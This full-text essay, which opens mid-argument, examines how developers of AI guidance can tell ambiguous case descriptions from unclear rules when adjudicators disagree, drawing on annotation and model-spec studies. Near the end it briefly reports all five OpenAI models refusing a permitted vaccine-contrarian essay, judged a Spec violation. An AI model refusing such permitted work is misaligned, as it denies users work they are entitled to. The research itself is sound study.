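The original 6 to 4 split scores 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, and each new version scores 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. Most of the split came from the missing diagnosis, and the rest came from the two people whose verdicts didn't depend on it.

The new verdicts could also have come out differently. If both versions had split 6 to 4, the diagnosis would not explain the disagreement, whatever the judges said they had assumed. If the version with dementia had received nine "help" verdicts but the healthy version had split 5 to 5, the new sentence would have settled one case and exposed a sharper dispute about the other. That dispute would not have shown up in the original count because half the panel was not thinking about healthy drivers.

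New verdicts are needed even from people who have already explained what they assumed, because people can come up with an assumption afterwards to justify a verdict. An adjudicator who simply thinks that old people shouldn't drive may say that he had dementia in mind because it sounds more reasonable. This will become clear if he still favors help when the description rules dementia out.

The developer can go back to the same ten people or recruit new ones. Asking the same people shows who changed their verdict, but they will notice the added sentence and may guess that it is supposed to matter. New people won't know that a sentence was added, but the developer then needs larger panels, because two panels of ten can differ by chance. In either case, some adjudicators should judge the original description in the second round. Developers pick cases because adjudicators disagreed about them,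 and some of that disagreement is due to chance, so agreement will tend to rise in a second round even if the description stays the same.

### Whether agreement rises

The closest published test of this procedure comes from research on language. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, gave crowdworkers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Linguists had judged that each pair contained an ambiguous sentence and had rewritten it once for each reading. Nine workers judged each original pair. They then marked which of three rewordings were possible readings of the ambiguous sentence, and judged the pair again with each rewording in place.

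One pair was "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Five workers answered "neither" and four saw a contradiction. When the first sentence said that John and Anna were married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction. When it said only that both were married, seven answered "neither" and two thought it implied the second sentence. Across all the pairs, agreement measured by kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

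The workers could also recognize readings that they had not used. On average, 93.7% of them accepted every true reading of a sentence. A developer could therefore follow the open question about assumptions with a list of possible ones. However, the workers accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were rough paraphrases of the ambiguous sentence. So if an adjudicator ticks "he might have dementia", the developer can't conclude that this possibility affected the verdict.

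These conditions were favorable because the linguists had already found each ambiguity and the rewording removed exactly that ambiguity. Dong and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the same kind of task, by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in which annotators still disagreed on many items after receiving more context. Extra context helps only if it supplies the missing fact about which people have made different assumptions. For example, a paragraph about the father's career would still leave readers guessing about his health.

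Clarification can also resolve more disagreements in some kinds of case than in others. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies how people label the connection between two passages, for instance as cause and effect or as one event after another. In 100 items labeled by the same three workers, it attributes 31% of the disagreement to inherent ambiguity. Some disagreement also came from missing context, as when workers given a fragment of a novel each imagined a different wider story. For offensive language, by contrast, Xu and Jurgens report that Sandri and others found the main source to be subjectivity, which clarification would do little to reduce. Even there, a few items depend on a missing fact. Khurana and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, where whether it is hate speech can depend on who wrote it.

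Context changes what people think an AI model should do. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking requests that look harmful and describing the circumstances in which someone might make them. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, each of the 450 requests had one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the resulting 900 items. The context significantly affected people's judgments (*p* < 0.0001).

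This is the two-version design on a large scale. A shift between versions doesn't show that people agree within each one, so a developer has to look at the split inside each version. If 70% of people approved of answering in the safe context and 30% in the unsafe one, the shift would be large, but each version would still score 0.84 for disagreement on the 0 to 1 scale.

An underspecified case may also produce no disagreement. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had an AI model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three other models. It rated the advice about 5 out of 7 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. In one of the paper's examples, advice on getting in shape for a big event suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has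 just finished treatment for anorexia.

The evaluator seems to have assumed an average user whenever it had no profile. It was an AI model, so this is only weak evidence about people, but ten adjudicators could easily do the same. If all ten picture a healthy father, they will all decline, and the developer will see no reason to clarify the case description. It is therefore worth asking adjudicators what they assumed in some of the unanimous cases too.

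### Range ratings

Asking judges for their assumptions on every case takes time, so a developer would benefit from a quicker way to spot ambiguous cases. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) presents one candidate, a rating tool for questions with answers on a scale. Each person marks the range of ratings they would accept, rather than a single rating. A wide range means the person finds the item ambiguous. If people mark narrow ranges in different places, they are each fairly sure of their answers but disagree with each other.

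To rate how toxic a comment is, a person first sets a lower bound. They move a marker up from the bottom of the scale, past examples that other people have rated, until it reaches one that is more toxic than the comment or that they can't tell apart from it. They set the upper bound in the same way, moving a second marker down from the top. Five to seven examples are spread along the scale, and others appear as the marker passes them.

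Chen and colleagues tried this by asking people to rate toxic comments, judge how filling food looked in photographs, and estimate ages from portraits. Shared examples made people more consistent with one another where they had no common understanding of the scale. The width of the ranges also gave information that the disagreement between people did not. The method costs more than collecting single ratings. Asking people how sure they are would be cheaper, but people are generally poor at judging this, as Chen and Zhang (2023) point out in *Judgment Sieve*.

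Chen and Zhang calculate two scores from the ranges. Take a scale of length 1, on which person *i* marks everything from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ. The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges over all *n* people:

*M*ₐ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

The disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap. For two people *i* and *j*, the overlap is the fraction of *i*'s range that lies inside *j*'s:

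Overlap(*i*, *j*) = max(min(*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ) − max(*l*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ), 0) / (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

Wide ranges overlap easily by chance. To correct for this, Chen and Zhang subtract the width of *j*'s range, which is the overlap they would expect if *j* had placed it at random. They add up the results over everyone else on the panel, average over all *n* people and reverse the sign:

*M*_d = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Overlap(*i*, *j*) − (*u*ⱼ − *l*ⱼ)]

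A positive score means the ranges overlap less than chance would predict, and a negative score means they overlap more. The table shows four ways Ann and Ben might rate the father's car, on a scale from 0 (the model should certainly decline) to 1 (it should certainly help).

| | Ann's range | Ben's range | Ambiguity (*M*ₐ) | Disagreement (*M*_d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unsure | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
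| Both sure, same view | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Both sure, opposite views | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Less sure, opposite views | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.40 | +0.40 |

In the first row, the ranges overlap from 0.3 to 0.8, a length of 0.5, which is 0.83 of each range. Subtracting the other person's width of 0.60 gives 0.23, and reversing the sign gives −0.23.

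The last two rows show a weakness of the disagreement score. When two ranges don't overlap, the score is just their average width. Ann and Ben therefore score lower when they are certain of opposite views than when they are less sure and slightly closer together. The distance between the ranges has no effect, so ranges of 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 would also score +0.10. The score also grows with the number of people, because the formula adds up the comparisons with everyone else. A developer who uses the score to rank cases should keep the panels the same size and look at the ranges as well.

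Other measures would classify some pairs differently. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, considers two experts who estimate the same probability, one at 0.3 to 0.6 and the other at 0.2 to 0.7. The midpoints are both 0.45, so comparing them shows no conflict, but comparing the endpoints shows some. The pair's score on Chen and Zhang's measure is −0.40, which means they agree more than chance would predict. Smithson regards it as an open question whether ambiguity and conflict are separate kinds of uncertainty, though several experiments suggest that they are. People also tend to prefer vague estimates that agree over precise ones that conflict.

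### Context compared with guidelines

Chen and Zhang used the two scores to test whether ambiguity and disagreement need different remedies. People rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. One group saw only the words or the comments. For context, a second group also saw a sentence using each word or the post that each comment replied to.

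A third group saw the items without context but with new guidelines. Other crowdworkers wrote these guidelines by rating the items, comparing their ranges in small online chats and proposing a guideline for similar items in future. The chats produced six guidelines on word similarity and five on toxicity, including "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Each of the three groups had 25 people per task, and each person rated ten items, so every item received five ratings from each group.

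| Change | Items | Effect on word pairs | Effect on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | The 10% with the highest ambiguity | Ambiguity fell 21.4% | Ambiguity fell 25.7% |
| Add guidelines | The 10% with the highest disagreement | Disagreement fell 22.2% | Disagreement fell 11.2% |
| Add context | All | Disagreement rose 2.06% | Disagreement rose 3.54% |

Each remedy reduced the problem it was meant for, and the reductions in the first two rows are statistically significant. The rises in the last row don't meet the threshold Chen and Zhang set in advance (*p* < 0.01), so they are only weak evidence that context can reveal new disagreements. Across all items, context still reduced ambiguity in both tasks, while guidelines had no significant effect on either score.

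The top 10% of 50 items is only five items, each with five ratings, so some of them probably had high scores by luck. Those scores would have fallen the next time anyone rated the items. Luck can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones. A fourth group that rated the items again without context or guidelines would have shown how much of the fall was due to luck.

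Chen and Zhang then used their existing ratings to simulate a targeted approach, which added context to the most ambiguous tenth of the items, added guidelines to any others in the most disputed tenth, and left the rest unchanged. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks. But at most a fifth of the items were treated, and the overall gain was not significant once the untreated items were counted. The experiment supports matching the remedy to the problem on the worst items, but it does not show whether a whole project benefits.

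### From ratings to verdicts

These results may not carry over to moral cases. A sentence that uses the word "bank" can show the rater which meaning is intended, leaving little to disagree about. A diagnosis of dementia settles one fact about the father, but people can still object to deceiving him. The toxicity task is a closer comparison, and Chen and Zhang suspect that people there could still disagree about what counts as toxic even when they knew what a comment was replying to.

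A verdict also has no middle option, whereas someone can rate a comment as moderately toxic. Chen and Zhang suggest that for questions with separate categories, people could assign a probability to each answer. Chen's dissertation, *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (2022), instead has people judge such questions using earlier decisions as precedents.

Dong and colleagues use a simpler method that needs only yes or no answers. They ask each person whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. For the father's car, a developer could ask "Should the model help?" and "Should the model decline?" Someone who answers yes and then no gets *x* = 1, someone who answers no and then yes gets *x* = 0, and someone who gives the same answer to both gets *x* = 0.5. The score *d*, with *h* now standing for the average of *x*, then divides exactly into two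 parts:

*d* = (4/*n*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ) + 4*s*²

The first part measures each person's indecision, and the second measures differences between people, where *s*² is the variance of *x* across the panel.

If six adjudicators firmly favor helping and four are firmly against it, indecision contributes 0 to the total and differences between people contribute 0.96. If a second panel has four people firmly in favor, two firmly against and four undecided, the average is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.96, but indecision contributes 0.40 and differences between people contribute 0.56. A clearer description seems more likely to help the second panel. It would help to ask the four undecided people what they would need to know, because some of them may have all the facts they want and think that either answer is acceptable.

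Like repeat judging, both methods miss ambiguity that people don't notice. An adjudicator who pictured a man with dementia will mark a narrow range near the top of the scale, and a colleague who pictured a healthy man will mark a narrow range near the bottom. With either method, this looks like plain disagreement.

Something like this happened in Chen and Zhang's experiment, where people found the pair "bank" and "money" more ambiguous in context because the example sentence was about a river bank. Those who saw the words alone had probably thought of the kind of bank that holds money, and had no reason to feel unsure. So while a wide range is a good reason to clarify a case, it is still worth asking about assumptions when the range is narrow.

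### Finding the missing detail

A description leaves out many details, most of which don't matter. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that tries to find the details that matter by generating questions about a situation. The system relied on Delphi, an earlier AI model that labeled short descriptions of behavior as good, OK or bad. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but not if the person is a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

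The system learned by trial and error. It wrote a question about a situation, and a second model invented two answers, one that would strengthen the usual judgment and one that would weaken it. The system added each answer to the description and had Delphi judge both versions. The further apart Delphi's two judgments were, the higher the reward for the question.

People evaluated questions on 500 situations by trying to think of one answer that would support their own first judgment and another that would reverse it. The system's questions scored 0.44 on allowing both answers, compared with 0.34 for a version without the trial-and-error training. Questions that began with "why" scored 0.37, so a developer without such a system could start by having adjudicators ask why the user wants what they asked for.

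To train the system, Pyatkin and colleagues asked crowdworkers what question they would ask first if a colleague wanted advice on a situation. Five people wrote a question for each of 6,425 situations, and more than one person asked exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. When the situation was tipping people decently, one worker asked whether the service was good and another asked whether the person could afford to tip. A developer working alone is likely to miss some gaps in the case description that adjudicators would notice, so it makes sense to collect questions from the whole panel.

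Pyatkin and colleagues measured how far apart two judgments were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a developer can also apply to verdicts. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of "help" and "decline" verdicts under two versions of a case, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

where KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over the two verdicts. The result is 0 when the versions get the same verdicts and 1 when they get completely opposite ones. For the two versions of the father, with 90% and 10% in favor of helping, it is 0.53. Suppose a developer also tries stating whether he lives alone, and 70% favor helping if he does and 60% if he doesn't. The divergence is then about 0.01, and the developer can leave that detail out.

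A missing detail explains a split only if it would change verdicts and the adjudicators filled it in differently. If the father were blind, nearly everyone would want him off the road, so a question about his eyesight would score highly. But if all ten adjudicators assumed he can see, his eyesight had nothing to do with their disagreement. ClarifyDelphi looks only for details that would change verdicts, so a developer still has to ask the adjudicators what they assumed.

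ClarifyDelphi also inherited Delphi's errors, and most of its crowdworkers lived in the United States, where people may consider different details decisive than people elsewhere do. Today's language models are much better at writing clarifying questions, but researchers have been slow to test how well the models notice missing information. Few studies of moral judgment check whether a model recognizes that it needs more information, and *Discerning What Matters* (2025) names ClarifyDelphi as a notable exception. The paper itself has models pick out the morally relevant features from a mass of other information, which is a related skill.

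In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose a fuller sequence for language tasks, in which a system would detect an ambiguity, classify it and write a clear version of the item for each reading before anyone judges it. They also say that no established method can separate disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by unclear instructions or the annotators themselves.

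### Details that steer the verdict

Adding a sentence to a case can change verdicts for reasons other than clarity. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people about 20 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Each person saw either the basic dilemma or a version with one change. The change might make the victims the reader's own family, describe their suffering vividly, or spell out the good that breaking the rule would do. The researchers meant to keep the actions and main outcomes the same across versions.

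All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. Support rose by 12.2 percentage points when the victims were close to the reader, 10.5 points when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 points when the text spelled out the benefits. Each increase amounts to about one verdict on a panel of ten. The survey was small, but it suggests that anyone who writes versions of a case could shift the verdicts by accident. "Last month he nearly hit a child" and "Last month he nearly hit a terrified little girl on her way to school" describe the same risk, but the second will probably get more votes for disabling the car.

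Testing the wording on an AI model first won't reliably catch this. Sauter and Schirmer found that spelling out the benefits in the text had the largest effect on most of the 22 models they tested but the smallest effect on people.

One safeguard is to include a version of the case with an added detail that shouldn't matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a similar test for AI models, which adds emotionally charged passages with no morally relevant facts before existing moral questions. A developer testing human adjudicators could add a sad but irrelevant sentence about the father's late wife. If that sentence changes as many verdicts as the diagnosis does, sympathy may explain the diagnosis's effect.

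Even a plainly worded detail can change more than one thing. Dementia makes a crash more likely, and it also makes the father less competent to decide for himself. If adjudicators switch to "help" when they read the diagnosis, the developer can't tell which of these changed their verdict. A version in which the father has failing eyesight but no cognitive decline would raise the risk without reducing his competence. If that version gets as many "help" verdicts as the one with dementia, the adjudicators probably switched because of the risk.

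A developer can't test every detail, because each yes-or-no detail doubles the number of versions. Five details make 32 versions, which require 320 verdicts from panels of ten. Chen and Zhang also expect diminishing returns from adding more context. And if the description lists enough facts, such as dementia, two crashes, a doctor's warning and a child in the passenger seat, all ten judges may agree because the case has become easy, and the developer will have learned little about the hard one.

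The original case is still needed alongside the new versions, because the guidance also has to cover requests that mention no diagnosis, perhaps by having the model ask. The new versions provide a verdict for each kind of father, which the developer needs to decide what the model should do when it doesn't know which kind it is dealing with.

Clarification can reasonably stop when the judges no longer report different assumptions, or when specifying the assumptions that still differ doesn't change how the judges split.

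## Unclear rules as a separate source of splits

Adjudicators can disagree even about a fully described case. Suppose the developer specifies that the father has failing eyesight but a clear mind. All ten adjudicators now picture the same man, but six still say "help" and four say "decline". They may be interpreting "interests" differently in the rule about third parties.

Two rules can also conflict. The guidance might require the model to help users prevent serious accidents but forbid it from ever helping anyone deceive a family member. All ten adjudicators may understand both rules the same way and agree that the plan would prevent an accident by deceiving the father. If the guidance doesn't give either rule priority, six may follow the first and four the second.

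### The rule-reading test

To find out whether the rule is causing the disagreement, the developer asks each adjudicator two questions about the case: "What does this rule require the model to do here?" and "If there were no rule, what would you want the model to do?" The developer then rewords the rule, leaves the case unchanged, and asks both questions again. The answers to the second question should stay the same because they don't depend on the rule. If they change, the adjudicators are reconsidering or answering carelessly.

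| What people think the rule requires | What they would prefer | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | They agree | The wording is at fault |
| They agree | They disagree | The rule is clear, but people disagree about whether it is a good one |
| They disagree | They disagree along the same lines | The wording is at fault, or people are reading their preferences into the rule |

Rewording the rule helps most when each judge's reading of it matches what that judge wants. Say the six who want the model to help all think the rule allows it, and the four who want it to refuse all think the rule forbids helping. The developer changes "act against the interests of a third party" to "endanger a third party's life or health". If all ten now think the rule allows the model to help, the old wording allowed two readings. If four still say the rule forbids helping to keep a man with failing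 eyesight off the road, they are probably reporting what they want. Disagreement about a text doesn't by itself show that the text is ambiguous, as Garner argues in *Ambiguity in Law*, a column for lawyers.

To detect a conflict between two rules, the developer can ask the panel what each rule requires alone and then what the two require together. If everyone agrees on each rule alone but the panel splits on the pair, the guidance needs an order of priority, and better definitions won't help. It takes less work to have adjudicators note which rule decided their verdict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes something similar for annotators, who usually leave no record of which guideline they applied to which item.

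### Setting preferences aside

The test relies on people being able to say what a rule requires while ignoring what they want. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, tested this on more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester. The students read ambiguous statutes and the facts of real cases. In one, a drug dealer had offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and he faced a longer sentence if this counted as "using" a firearm. The students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy and, setting that preference aside, which side had the better reading of the statute.

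The second question came in three versions. Some students chose the reading that best fit the text's ordinary meaning, some chose the one that best fit the drafters' intent, and others chose the one that ordinary readers of English would think best. All answers were on a four-point scale from the defendant's side to the government's. Across four cases, when the question was about ordinary meaning, students who strongly wanted the government to win scored about 1.6 points closer to its reading than students who strongly wanted the defendant to win. The gap was about 1.4 points for the drafters' intent but only 0.6 for ordinary readers.

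One case was about whether a seller of pornography had to know that a performer was a minor. Among students who strongly favored the government, 85% thought the government's reading fit the ordinary meaning better, but only 37% of those asked about ordinary readers thought such readers would agree. These are correlations, so some students may have formed their preference after reading the statute, although the order of the questions made no difference.

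A developer could therefore ask adjudicators how an ordinary reader would interpret the rule. But an adjudicator with an unusual reading may not reveal it when asked to predict other people's, so it is safer to ask for their own reading too. If adjudicators disagree even about how ordinary readers would interpret the rule, the disagreement probably comes from the wording.

Instructions about how to read a rule may also help. In two preregistered studies of 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, Katz found that sympathy for one side swayed people less when they had to follow a law's plain meaning than when they had to consider the legislature's intention or policy. Farnsworth and colleagues found no such advantage for ordinary meaning over intent. Sympathy for a person may be easier to put aside than an opinion about policy, and adjudicators in the father's case could have both.

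People with no stake in the outcome can also read a rule differently, because some give more weight to its text and others to its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes an apartment that bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, and a visitor with filthy bare feet does the reverse. When 115 people judged cases like these, both text and purpose affected whether they thought someone had broken the rule.

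### Instructions that invite or exclude opinion

Annotation instructions can ask people for their own view or ask them to apply someone else's. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive, and argue that a project should choose one. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

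| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, using only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking people to apply criteria didn't by itself reduce disagreement. People given only a short definition disagreed as much as people giving their own opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The people given the definition had probably fallen back on their own views. A one-sentence principle in AI guidance is closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines, so adjudicators who split over one may be reporting their own preferences to the developer.

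The high agreement in the second group shows that people could apply the guidelines, but they may not have accepted them. In the rule-reading test, judges answer both a prescriptive and a descriptive question about the same case, so there is no need to choose between the two approaches.

### Judging facts and judging violations

A developer might break a rule into factual questions, such as whether the plan would deceive the father, and work out the verdict from the answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this gives different results from asking about the rule directly.

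The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's pet code and guidelines for forum comments. Each code banned three features. The pet code, for instance, banned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments. One group of people marked which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person marked any of the three. Another group saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group judged each item.

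The two procedures are logically equivalent, but marking features produced more violations, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63.3% of the meals whose features people had disagreed about. For 11 of the 12 features, people who saw the code were also less likely to say that the feature was present. For example, people deciding whether a dog broke the rules were less likely to call it "large" than people describing it.

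Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether people who saw the code answered differently only because they had more context. A third group marked features after learning what the judgment was for, such as whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, but without seeing the code. Their answers also differed significantly from those of the people who judged violations. In smaller checks, asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did the order in which people judged the features and the violation.

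One interpretation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could get somebody into trouble. The study didn't test this, and its participants were crowdworkers in the United States and Canada applying invented rules. Still, an adjudicator might well agree that the plan deceives the father and goes against his wishes, and then deny that it breaks a rule against doing either. A developer should ask everyone the same form of question, since asking half the panel about features and half about the rule could create a split by itself.

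Later work found a related shift in AI models. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 conversations against a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, using each of its 57 rules alone and all 57 together. Depending on the model, judgments differed significantly for between 65% and 79% of the rules, and in nearly all of these cases the model was more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, an AI model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the full set.

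The more rules there were, the more often a model's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Making the models go through the rules one by one reduced the contradictions for three models and increased them for two. Liao and colleagues didn't test people, but a developer can easily check whether people's readings change by running the rule-reading test both with the disputed rule alone and with the full guidance.

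### Stress-testing a specification

A developer with hundreds of rules also has to decide which ones to test, and one way is to look for requests on which AI models behave differently. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere did this in October 2025 in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. In other versions, the user favors one of the two values. This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios.

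Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and matched the twelve real answers to this scale. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

*D* = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

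The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six of the twelve models score 5 on social equity and the other six score 2. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and the divergence was much wider in more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked the answers from OpenAI's five models against the Model Spec, which all five are supposed to follow. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and rated each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges did not rate it compliant.

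The most informative figure is how often all five models' answers failed. If the models answer very differently, at least one answer should satisfy clear and consistent guidance, so when none does, the guidance itself may be at fault. All five answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% in those with the most.

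Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a faulty rule, but most disagreements have some other explanation. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one answer passed in about 90% of scenarios. In the sample of strong disagreements, 77% of scenarios had both passing and failing answers, which may simply mean that some models follow the Spec better than others.

Zhang and colleagues examined examples and found both contradictions and ambiguous wording in the Spec. One contradiction is between the principle that models should assume users have good intentions and the restriction on dangerous information. If someone asks for information that is risky but useful in legitimate research, refusing breaks the first and answering breaks the second. The pricing question is an example of ambiguous wording. One model stressed fairness to poorer customers and another stressed the market. Both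 failed the compliance check for breaking the instruction to "assume an objective point of view", but the Spec doesn't specify what an objective answer to such a question would be.

The judges often disagreed about compliance too. Over 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. After reviewing such cases, the researchers attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Spec, and few to a judge missing something.

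This also makes the violation rates less certain. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five answers fail in 49.4% of the most divisive scenarios instead of 9.7%.

### Measuring and rewording unclear rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how unclear individual rules are and then tried to fix them. They turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into 56 one-sentence rules, and had five AI models judge whether real chatbot responses complied with each one. They scored disagreement by entropy, where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges giving answer *y*:

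*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

With five judges answering yes or no, the score is 0 if they are unanimous, 0.72 if they split 4 to 1 and 0.97 if they split 3 to 2.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the responses. The judges split most often, 94% of the time, on a rule that required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. This may be because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. The rule doesn't specify whether a response that recognizes no rights, such as a soup recipe, violates it. A rule can therefore be unclear about when it applies even if everyone understands its words.

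He and his colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. In the first, they left the rule unchanged and told the judges how to interpret it, for example by its literal words or by its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five most disputed rules. For the equality rule, average entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when judges treated anything the rule didn't list as deliberately left out. But no instruction worked best for every rule. On a rule about showing a desire only for humanity's benefit, most instructions added more disagreement than they removed.

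The second remedy is to reword the rule. One AI model proposed new wordings, and another judged responses under each of the 12 interpretive instructions, as if it were 12 different readers. For five rules, the best rewordings cut average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on 5,000 conversations that had not been used to find them.

Some of this agreement came from changing what the rule requires. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" them. The soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but responses no longer have to speak out against torture and slavery. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in any of the five selected rewordings. The group did object to others. One method turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include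 an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, even though the rule's meaning has changed, so a developer should always ask people whether a reworded rule still means what was intended.

More detail can also make judges agree on a wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had AI models decide which legal requirements an automated checker could verify. Adding a decision procedure, boundary rules and worked examples reduced the share of contested items by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and 19.6 points for the rules of FINRA, a US financial regulator. The extra detail improved on the models' earlier majority vote for 71 items, but the paper concludes that overall it made the models less accurate even as they agreed more.

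### Whether models can stand in for people

Most of this evidence about AI guidance comes from models judging models, because they are cheap enough to run on thousands of cases. It is less clear how well their disagreements match those of human adjudicators. Dong and colleagues compared simulated raters with human ones on university speech policies, the only domain they tested, and found a substantial correlation between how much a policy divided the simulated raters and how much it divided people.

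Models seem better at reproducing people's average judgment than the spread around it. In the experiment with shoes and similar rules, Nunes and colleagues found that four models weighed text and purpose much as people did. The models' answers varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 to 0.70 compared with 1.16 for people, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's settings to match human variation. The difference was significant for two of the four models. Each model's figure came from its own repeated answers, so a panel of different models might vary more. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* recommends using models from several companies, because models from the same family share biases and may agree even when a rule is unclear.

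Models from different companies can disagree for reasons unrelated to a rule's wording. In a summary of the stress test, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training data and methods also affect how models behave. They also acknowledge that their list of values came from Claude's conversations and that Claude did most of the scoring, and they suggest collecting human feedback on the scenarios next.

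Agreement among models is weak evidence that a rule is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that the refusals violated the Spec's principles on presenting any point of view. A developer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this case. Models are most useful for finding passages that people should review. The rule-reading test can then show whether people also disagree about those passages.

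### Rules that are vague on purpose

Clearer wording may seem pointless if drafters chose a vague word because they couldn't agree. He et al. note that ambiguity helps to build consensus, since each drafter can assume that the text has the meaning they prefer. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* argues that opposing groups may all vote for a vague provision even if each thinks it will probably lose the dispute over its meaning. Suppose a group values its own reading at 10 and the rival reading at −3, compared with having no rule. If its reading has a 40% chance of prevailing, the group's expected gain from the provision is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

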